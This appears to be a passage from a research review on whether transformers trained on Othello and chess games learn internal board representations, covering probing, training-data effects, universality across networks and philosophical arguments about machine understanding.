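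In expert games, the order of moves may also hint at how strong the players are, and stronger players choose different moves on the same board. A network that used this hint would predict moves better but get a lower compression score. The researchers also considered other thresholds and rules for accepting moves, but any rule based on the network's probabilities has some trouble telling an unpopular move from an illegal one. The score of 0.00 is therefore weak evidence that the championship network doesn't represent the board consistently.

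### Forcing the network off its usual path

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* includes another test that does not use the threshold. The network plays out a game by always choosing its most probable move, but the researchers sometimes replace that move with another legal one. The replacement is either random or the legal move that the network ranked lowest. The table shows how many games stayed legal throughout.

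| Network and replacement | 0% of moves replaced | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship, random | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Championship, lowest-ranked | 100% | 70% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Synthetic, random | 100% | 99% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Synthetic, lowest-ranked | 100% | 98% | 99% | 96% | 97% |

The study concludes that the championship network "fails immediately". If each move has a 1% chance of being replaced, about 55% of 60-move games have no replacements. Assuming all of those games stayed legal, only about a quarter of the games with at least one random replacement stayed legal, and about a third of the games with at least one lowest-ranked replacement.

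The low full-game scores exaggerate the network's weakness, because one illegal move anywhere fails the whole game. The championship network makes errors in 5.17% of ordinary championship positions. If those errors were independent, it would complete only about 4% of full games without an error, which is close to the 5% and 1% in the table for a 10% replacement rate. The perfect score without replacements is also less impressive than it looks, because it may come from very few distinct games. A network that always plays its most probable move from the same start plays the same game every time.

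Assuming that a game has 60 moves and that errors are equally likely throughout, the results for random replacements imply that the championship network's error rate per move would be about 5% with a tenth of the moves replaced, 10% with a quarter and 14% with half. These figures are rough, since 1% probably means a single game. They are broadly consistent with *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, in which a network trained on real games predicted legal moves 95% of the time on random sequences. So the championship network gets worse in unfamiliar positions, but it still predicts legal moves in most of them.

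### Taxi routes show the same pattern

In the same study, the researchers trained three transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, each with a different type of route. One learned from shortest paths, one from shortest paths after random changes to the length of each street to imitate traffic, and one from random walks. All three proposed a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. The last column shows how many routes stayed valid when the researchers replaced a tenth of the turns with the network's lowest-ranked legal turn.

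| Training routes | Number of routes | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

The number of routes differs here too, but it explains less. The second network was trained on over ten times as many routes as the first and had about 17 times as many parameters, yet their scores are nearly the same. The third had the same number of parameters as the second and three times as many routes, and it scored far better on every measure. The detour results also don't depend on a threshold. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that the variety of the routes mattered in itself.

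But random data isn't always varied. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports that random walks through planning problems often go round in circles and stay near where they started, so the researchers also tried walks that weren't allowed to return to an earlier state. Othello doesn't have this problem because every move adds a disc, so no position can repeat within a game.

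### The same number of Othello games

Yuan and Søgaard trained their seven language models on subsets of both collections, so the two can be compared using the same amount of data. These are the top-1 errors of the versions that were not pretrained on text.

| Model | 2,000 games: championship | 2,000 games: synthetic | 20,000 games: championship | 20,000 games: synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.8% | 49.2% | 17.7% | 26.8% |
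| BART | 25.2% | 73.6% | 16.6% | 31.7% |
| T5 | 20.9% | 65.8% | 15.2% | 28.7% |
| Flan-T5 | 23.4% | 35.6% | 4.8% | 23.7% |
| LLaMA-2 | 27.8% | 57.1% | 16.5% | 35.4% |
| Mistral | 22.1% | 48.2% | 14.8% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 25.2% | 45.9% | 17.3% | 37.8% |

With equal numbers of games, the networks trained on championship games make fewer errors in 13 of these 14 comparisons, and the pretrained versions do so in all 14. Networks trained on championship games can make fewer errors even when the synthetic set is much larger, though not when the full synthetic set is used. Without pretraining, error rates range from 3.6 to 5.7% with all of the roughly 112,000 championship training games, and from 7.7 to 16.3% with 2 million synthetic games.

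Yuan and Søgaard tested each network on held-out games of the kind it had trained on, so their results don't show that networks learn the rules better from expert games. Expert games are probably an easier test. Many of these games begin with openings that also occur in the training games, so a network can often repeat a move it has seen in exactly the same position.

Top-1 error also misses more mistakes in expert games. Suppose a network wrongly gives the illegal move c4 a probability of 12%. In a random game, the nine legal moves share the other 88%, just under 10% each, so c4 is the most probable move and counts as an error. If experts play c3 half the time, a network trained on their games can make the same mistake about c4 and still rank c3 first. It then gets a perfect score for that position, although it has learned no more about c4.

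The comparison does rule out one simple explanation of Li's results, that legal moves in expert games are unusually hard for networks to predict. A fair test of what the networks have learned would use both kinds of games for each network. *MetaOthello* doesn't provide this either. It gives each single-game network 20 million games, but it varies the rules rather than the quality of play.

### Random and human games in chess

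Balogh and Jelasity make a better-matched comparison, though for chess. They trained the same 12-layer architecture separately on 500,000 random games and 500,000 high-quality human games, then applied linear probes to the last layer.

| Measure | Random games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in held-out games of the same kind | 96.3% | 96.4% |
| Squares that the probe reads correctly | 84.2% | 90.1% |
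| The same, ignoring squares correctly read as empty | 60.1% | 74.7% |
| Games with an illegal move against a random opponent | 60.9% | 72.4% |

The two networks make legal moves at about the same rate, but probes read the board more accurately from the one trained on human games, the opposite of the Othello result. Part of this advantage may arise because the human games are shorter, averaging 75 moves against 97 for the random ones, and the probes get worse at identifying pieces as a game goes on.

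The last row comes closer to giving both networks the same test, because both had to reply to random legal moves, although each game began with ten moves from the network's own training set. On this test, the network trained on human games did worse, even though its games were shorter (65 moves on average, against 79). So with half a million games, training on human play made the board easier to read from the network, but the network was less reliable at making legal moves in unfamiliar positions.

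That disadvantage seems to go away with more data. A network trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in 4.9% of its games against a random opponent, compared with 9.3% for a network trained on 10 million random games and tested against the same opponent. The first network's games were about half as long, so the illegal-move rates per move are similar.

The strongest opponent, which steers towards positions where an illegal reply is likely, succeeded in about 39% of games against the network trained on 16 million human games. When 60 random moves came first, it succeeded in 86%. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the network had looked reliable mainly because it stayed close to familiar games. Against the network trained on random games, the same opponent succeeded in 97.2% of games. The network made an illegal move in 44.5% of games, and the opponent's other successes came when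 the network wrongly predicted that the game was over.

They also tried to remove the players' preferences while keeping the positions from human games, by training the network to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves instead of predicting the move the player chose. On the 16 million human games, this cut illegal moves in ordinary test games from 0.15% to 0.02%. Preferences may therefore be part of what makes the rules hard to learn from good games. But this training also shows the network every legal move in each position, which gives it much more information about the rules.

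### A large set of human games

The poor results with human Othello games led Karvonen (2024) to ask, in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, whether networks form robust internal representations of the board only when they train on synthetic games. He suspected the Othello collection was too small. Chess has far more recorded games, so he trained transformers on 16 million games from Lichess, a public chess site. The transformers had 8 and 16 layers and the same width as the standard model. The input was the written record of a game, one character at a time.

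The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes with player-relative labels classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. The smaller network made legal moves 99.6% of the time, and probes on it classified 99.1% of squares correctly.

Karvonen then tested whether the networks use their representation of the board. In 5,000 positions, he found a piece the network was about to move, subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, and sampled five new moves. Without the edit, 40.5% of the larger network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, and most of the others still moved that piece. With the edit, 92.0% were legal. In the smaller network, editing the fifth layer alone made 85.5% of moves legal, compared with 42.5% for the last layer. As in the standard model, the board representation influences moves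 most in the middle layers.

So training on human games doesn't prevent a network from forming a representation of the board that can be read and that affects its moves. But the chess result is limited evidence about Othello, for two reasons. First, chess notation names the piece and the square it moves to, so much of the board follows from a record of which piece moved where, whereas Othello notation doesn't name the discs a move flips. Second, most of the Lichess players aren't experts. Their average rating is 1,690, ordinary club strength, and their mistakes lead to a wider range of positions than championship play does.

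Human games did teach the network something that random games could not, namely how skilled the players were. A probe could tell weak players' games from strong players' games with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% on an untrained network. When Karvonen started games with 20 random moves, the probe classified 99.4% of them as weak play, and the larger network won only 16.7% of its games against a chess engine. Adding a "high skill" direction to its activations raised this to 43.2%, so the network had apparently been predicting the moves of a weak player. This supports the suspicion that the compression test can penalise a network for using real information, because a network that tracks skill may correctly predict different moves on the same board.

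A recent result from outside board games also suggests that the amount of training data matters. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) describes a model that predicts what happens when an agent takes a given action in a small set of connected rooms. After training on 150 expert runs, the model predicted whatever the expert would probably have done, regardless of the action it received. After 300,000 runs of the same kind, it responded almost perfectly to the action. The comparison with Othello is loose, since an Othello network has to predict the moves themselves, but the result shows that a model can copy the expert when data is scarce and learn the underlying rules from more of the same data.

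### What nobody has tried in Othello

The missing experiment is simple. A strong Othello program could generate millions of expert-level games, much as Balogh and Jelasity used 8 million games played by a chess engine. A researcher could then train four networks, one on 112,000 games and one on 20 million games of each kind, random and expert, and test them all on both random and expert positions. Player-relative probes would be essential, because Li's probes for the championship network used colour labels. If probes recovered the board as accurately from the network trained on 20 million expert games as from the standard model, the championship network's weakness would be due to having too few training games.

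There is least evidence on how a network trained on championship games computes the board. The studies of rule-like neurons and heuristics used networks trained on random games, and no published study appears to have repeated them on a network trained on expert games. Such a network could well compute the board differently, because a heuristic's accuracy depends on the games. For example, neuron L1N421 in the standard model treats a move on a certain edge square as having captured the column below it, which is sometimes wrong in random games. Experts choose edge moves carefully, so the same heuristic might be right more or less often in their games. If it were nearly always right, training would do little to make later layers correct it, and the network would keep making the mistake in positions that experts avoid.

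## How far can a finding from one trained network be generalised?

Research on simpler tasks suggests that other Othello networks would use the same general kinds of computation as the standard model, but with different individual neurons. Nobody has tested this for Othello. The question also matters to philosophers who cite Othello-GPT in arguments about whether language models understand anything, because some of those arguments depend on how typical Othello-GPT is.

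One network alone can establish very little about the rest. Suppose a share p of all networks trained in a certain way rely mainly on heuristics. If researchers examine n of these networks, the chance that all n rely mainly on heuristics is pⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, finding heuristics in one network is compatible with a p as low as 5%. Researchers would have to find them in ten out of ten networks to put p above 74%, and in 59 out of 59 to put it above 95%.

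A researcher can generalise from fewer networks if there is a reason to expect the others to be alike. The player-relative encoding can be expected in other networks because the capture rule is the same for both players, and probes on separately trained transformers have confirmed it. Some heuristics can also be expected in any transformer with few layers, because it can't update a complete board after every move. But a researcher can't infer from this how much such a transformer relies on them.

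### Universality and the Rashomon effect

The universality hypothesis is that networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. A circuit is a group of connected components that carries out one computation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explains that whether the hypothesis is true determines what kind of circuits research makes sense. If it is true, a circuit worked out in one network is a discovery about many networks.

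*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong and weak forms of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, the networks share underlying principles, but each implements them with a somewhat arbitrary choice of features and circuits.

However, many different computations can produce the same outputs, so training need not settle on any particular one. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives three reasons why a network might end up with a patchwork of local solutions even when a unified one exists. A large network has room for both. Training proceeds by small improvements, so it may well reach a patchwork first. Once the network makes few errors, it has little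 pressure to reorganise unless the training also penalises complexity.

Language models provide some evidence for each view. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that only 1 to 5% of neurons had counterparts across GPT-2 models trained from different random weights. But single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which could hide similarities between the models. The survey also reports that Lan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, and found them highly similar across architectures, sizes and training regimes. Finding similar features is roughly equivalent to being able to read the board from several Othello networks, so it doesn't show that the models compute those features in the same way.

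### Group operations: the same method with different parts

Chughtai and colleagues could compare networks more exactly because the features a network might use for their task can be listed mathematically. They trained small networks to combine two elements of a group. One of their groups consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying both in turn.

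A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix ρ to every rearrangement, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. The researchers concluded that their networks look up the matrices for a and b, multiply them, and score each possible answer by

$$\mathrm{score}(c) = \mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. It is largest when applying a and b and then undoing c returns every object to where it started, as happens for the correct answer.

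The group has several representations, and a network can use any one of them or add up the scores from several. The simplest useful one, "sign", is +1 or −1 depending on whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, which only narrows 120 possible answers to 60. Another, called "standard", uses 4×4 matrices and is enough on its own to identify the answer. In the network the researchers studied most closely, 119 of the 128 hidden neurons were used for the standard representation and seven for the sign. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that carries the standard matrix for the combined rearrangement made the network do worse than random guessing.

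They then repeated the analysis on seven groups, training an MLP and a transformer on each with four random seeds per combination. They also trained the MLP on the group of 120 with 50 seeds. The matrix method fitted all the networks. For every group and architecture, the representations a network learned explained, on average, at least 93% of the variation in its input and output weights.

However, the representations that networks learned varied across the 50 seeds, in both kind and number. The most common were sign and standard, and no network learned the six-dimensional one. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs, although they had more parameters. The researchers take this as compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reaches the same conclusion but cites this study,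 so it isn't independent support.

If Othello is similar, another network would also have exact detectors for capture patterns and rough heuristics for ownership, but it needn't have anything like neuron L1N421. The comparison would be harder, though, because there is no list of possible heuristics as there is of the 960 capture patterns that exact detectors could cover. A researcher who failed to find L1N421's condition in a second network would need a new search to learn whether that network uses other heuristics or an exact method.

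### The clock and the pizza

For a while, changing a network's architecture seemed to change the algorithm it learned for modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 is 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues reported that transformers learn it in one of two ways, depending on their attention. Both methods start by placing the numbers around a circle.

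The clock method adds the two angles. On a 12-hour dial, 2 + 4, 1 + 5 and 12 + 6 all land on 6. The pizza method treats each number as an arrow from the centre of the dial and adds the arrows. For 2 + 4 the result points at 3, halfway between the two numbers. For 1 + 5 it also points at 3 but is shorter, and for 12 + 6 the arrows cancel out. In general, the length is

$$2\,\left|\cos\frac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right|$$

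where the θ's are the two angles. A network that uses the pizza method should therefore respond more strongly when a and b are close together on the circle, whereas the clock method is indifferent to the distance. Later steps can recover the right answer from either, helped by the fact that the network uses several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute that there were two algorithms in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025). They downloaded networks that Zhong's group had trained and analysed all the neurons that used the same circle together, instead of interpreting them one by one. In the supposed clock network, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc as in the pizza network, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variation. The clock network also responded most strongly when the two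 numbers were close. They report similar results for hundreds of circuits and conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

Architecture still made some difference. They describe each neuron in the first layer by

$$N(a,b) = \cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R)$$

where the φ's are shifts that the neuron learns. In networks that add the vectors for the two numbers before the first layer, the two shifts match and the neurons together form a disc. In a network that receives the two vectors side by side, the shifts were independent. Its neurons formed a torus, the surface of a ring, which needs four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the disc and the torus as one class, because flattening the torus in a certain way gives the disc. Someone who describes the networks in more detail could reasonably call them different.

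The same choice affects how far an Othello finding generalises. The description "stores the board as mine and yours" fits many transformers, but "guesses about a column when someone plays A4" may fit only one. In the modular-addition dispute, the apparent difference between the clock and pizza algorithms came from how researchers had analysed the networks. The difference in decision-tree results between the standard Othello model and the small 6×6 network could also come from the analysis.

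A correct output pattern does not identify the algorithm that produced it. Freeborn trained a transformer on addition modulo 113, broke its scores down into waves, and found that they were concentrated on a small fraction of the possible waves. He treats this as strong evidence that the network has a model of modular addition. But some of that concentration would appear in any network whose scores depend only on the sum, even one that had memorised the addition table.

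### Othello in arguments about understanding

One good example is enough to show that neural networks *can* do something, but showing that they usually do it takes many. The philosophers who cite Othello-GPT make both kinds of argument, and they rely on different claims about the network.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call the Othello studies tentative evidence that transformers can acquire world models, at least in toy domains. On the theories of representation they discuss, an activation pattern represents something only if it carries information about that thing, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can be wrong. Probes and interventions on the standard Othello model cover the first two conditions, and the mistakes of neuron L1N421 are a likely example of the third. This argument needs only one network, and it doesn't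 matter how that network computes the board.

Millière and Buckner say that extending the conclusion to language models presumably requires two further conditions: text must contain enough information about the world, and the pressure to predict text must be strong enough to make a model learn that information. In 2024, they saw limited evidence that most existing models met these conditions. Studying more Othello networks wouldn't help much to settle this, because a list of moves determines the whole board, while a description of the world leaves most things out.

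In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish understanding of concepts, of the state of the world, and of principles. They present Othello-GPT as a clear case of a model that tracks a changing state of the world. The table lists the premises their use of Othello relies on.

| Premise | What it requires | Where the evidence comes from |
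|---|---|---|
| The board has a simple internal format | A readable board | Several transformers |
| The format mirrors the board's layout | A readable board | Mainly the standard model |
| Moves depend on the stored board | A used board | The standard model and a few other transformers |
| The network treats the squares as a connected system | A used board | A few positions in the championship network |
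| Different language models converge on similar boards | A readable board in every model | Yuan and Søgaard's alignment scores |
| The network mixes several kinds of mechanism | A known method of computation | The standard model |

The premises about format and use are well supported. For layout, Beckmann and Queloz plotted the probe directions for all the squares and found that those for neighbouring squares lie close together, but they note that they didn't test whether the network uses this arrangement. Lee and colleagues' later comparison with random codes suggests that some of the pattern comes from the probing itself.

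The argument combines properties of two networks, and nobody has found all of them in one. The premise about a connected system is based on the influence of distant squares in the network trained on championship games. The standard model, which provides the evidence for the simple format and the precise edits, hardly showed this influence.

The premise that different networks converge on the same board representation is the weakest, because Yuan and Søgaard's alignment has no baseline and compares networks that often predicted illegal moves. Without this premise, there would still be a good case that one transformer tracks a board, but little reason to think that language models in general learn the same representation.

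Beckmann and Queloz use the standard model's heuristics to argue that language models combine mechanisms of very uneven quality and so deserve less trust than their good behaviour suggests. They don't claim that Othello-GPT has grasped the capture rule, and their example of principled understanding is modular addition. Their conclusion does depend on how networks compute, but they also cite studies of arithmetic and factual recall in much larger models, so it would still hold if the standard model turned out to be unusual. Their suggestion that Othello-GPT relies less on its internal board representation near the end of a game is less well supported, since Nanda and colleagues' edits to that representation still worked at that stage.

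Freeborn concludes that Othello-GPT has a systematic understanding of "the Othello game and the state of the board". By his definition, this requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, stands in a stable relation to its subject, and supports reliable predictions. He distinguishes between showing that researchers can read the board state from the network and showing that the network uses it. Together, those two findings are enough to support his conclusion about the state of the board.

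Understanding the game is more demanding, because he defines the game as the process that changes the board after each move, together with the condition for a legal move. Whether the network has a model of that process depends on how it computes the positions of the discs from the moves. A network that uses heuristics could still understand the game to some degree, since on his account understanding comes in degrees and heuristics that are mostly right capture real regularities. But a network that applied exact conditions would understand the game better than one that relied on heuristics and corrected their errors, and nobody can yet rank Othello networks in this way.

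His wider hypothesis is that deep learning typically produces "fractured" understanding, a patchwork of locally reliable pieces. As a mild form of this in Othello, he points to the network labelling discs as mine and yours instead of black and white. The standard model's heuristics would be a better example, but they would still come from one network, and the hypothesis is about what training usually produces.

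### A comparison that could settle it

The experiments proposed so far vary one thing at a time. A decisive comparison would vary architecture, size, training games and random seed in combination, because their effects may depend on each other. For example, a narrow network might need exact rules only if it is also recurrent, or heuristics might be reliable enough without correction only in expert games.

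One workable design combines three architectures (transformer, LSTM and Mamba), two widths and two training sets of 20 million games each. One training set has random games, and the other has games played by a strong Othello program that varies its moves. With ten seeds for every combination, that makes 120 networks. Chughtai and colleagues trained about as many, although theirs were far smaller.

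The networks have to be matched on legal play, so a researcher would save copies of each network during training and compare the copies that first reach the same top-k legality, say 99%, on a shared test set of random and expert positions. The finished networks need comparing as well, because a copy from the middle of training might not yet use the network's final method. Networks trained on modular addition, for example, memorise examples first and find the general method much later. If some combination of architecture and training data never reaches 99%, that is also worth reporting.

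Every network would then go through the same tests:

1. Probe every layer with both kinds of labels, compare the accuracy with the probe floor, and edit the stored board.
2. For each of the 960 capture patterns, use half of the games to find the units that detect it. A unit is an MLP neuron in a transformer and an element of the hidden state in an LSTM, with an equivalent in Mamba. Switch those units off in the other half of the games and compare the move's probability with that in a control position, as Singh and colleagues did.
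3. Find the units that push a square towards "mine" or "yours", and measure how often the push is wrong. Give more weight to units with a larger effect.
4. Switch off the units that matter most for captures in one corner of the board, and check whether the network still tracks captures in the other three.

The last test looks for a shared rule whose form may be unknown. If a network uses one computation everywhere, damaging it should disrupt captures all over the board, whereas damaging square-specific rules or heuristics should mostly affect captures in the corner. Since units can have several functions, the researcher should also switch off equally active units unrelated to captures, as a control.

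Researchers need to check the tests on networks whose method is known. Otherwise a negative result will be as hard to interpret as the failed test of flip detectors in the standard model. Millière and Buckner describe RASP, a programming language whose programs can be compiled into the weights of a transformer. Researchers could use it to build one transformer that replays the game exactly, with as many layers as that takes, and another that estimates ownership from a fixed list of heuristics. If the tests don't distinguish these two, they won't work on trained networks, which are much messier.

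### Which results would favour a stable balance?

The standard model uses exact detectors for many legal moves and probably uses heuristics for ownership. The table lists what different results would imply about whether this mix is typical.

| Result | Implication |
|---|---|
| Detectors cover most patterns, and ownership units are often wrong, in every combination | The balance is robust, even if individual neurons differ |
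| The figures vary widely between seeds of the same combination | The balance depends on the training run, and the standard model may be unusual |
| Narrow networks have fewer detectors and a shared rule | The balance depends on spare capacity |
| LSTMs rarely make ownership errors internally, but transformers often do | Heuristics compensate for having too few layers to replay the game |
| Networks trained on expert games rely on different heuristics, about equally often | The balance is robust, but the heuristics depend on the games |
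| Networks trained on expert games rely on heuristics much more or less often | The balance depends on the training games |

Averages over seeds could mislead if some seeds produce networks with exact ownership rules and others produce networks with heuristics, so a study should publish the figures for every network.

Exact detectors for legal moves may appear in nearly every network, while the methods for tracking who owns each square may vary from one training run to the next. In any network that represents the board, checking whether a move is legal requires the same few squares, which leaves limited room for different solutions. Ownership depends on the whole history of the game, and a network could combine many different partial clues to work it out.
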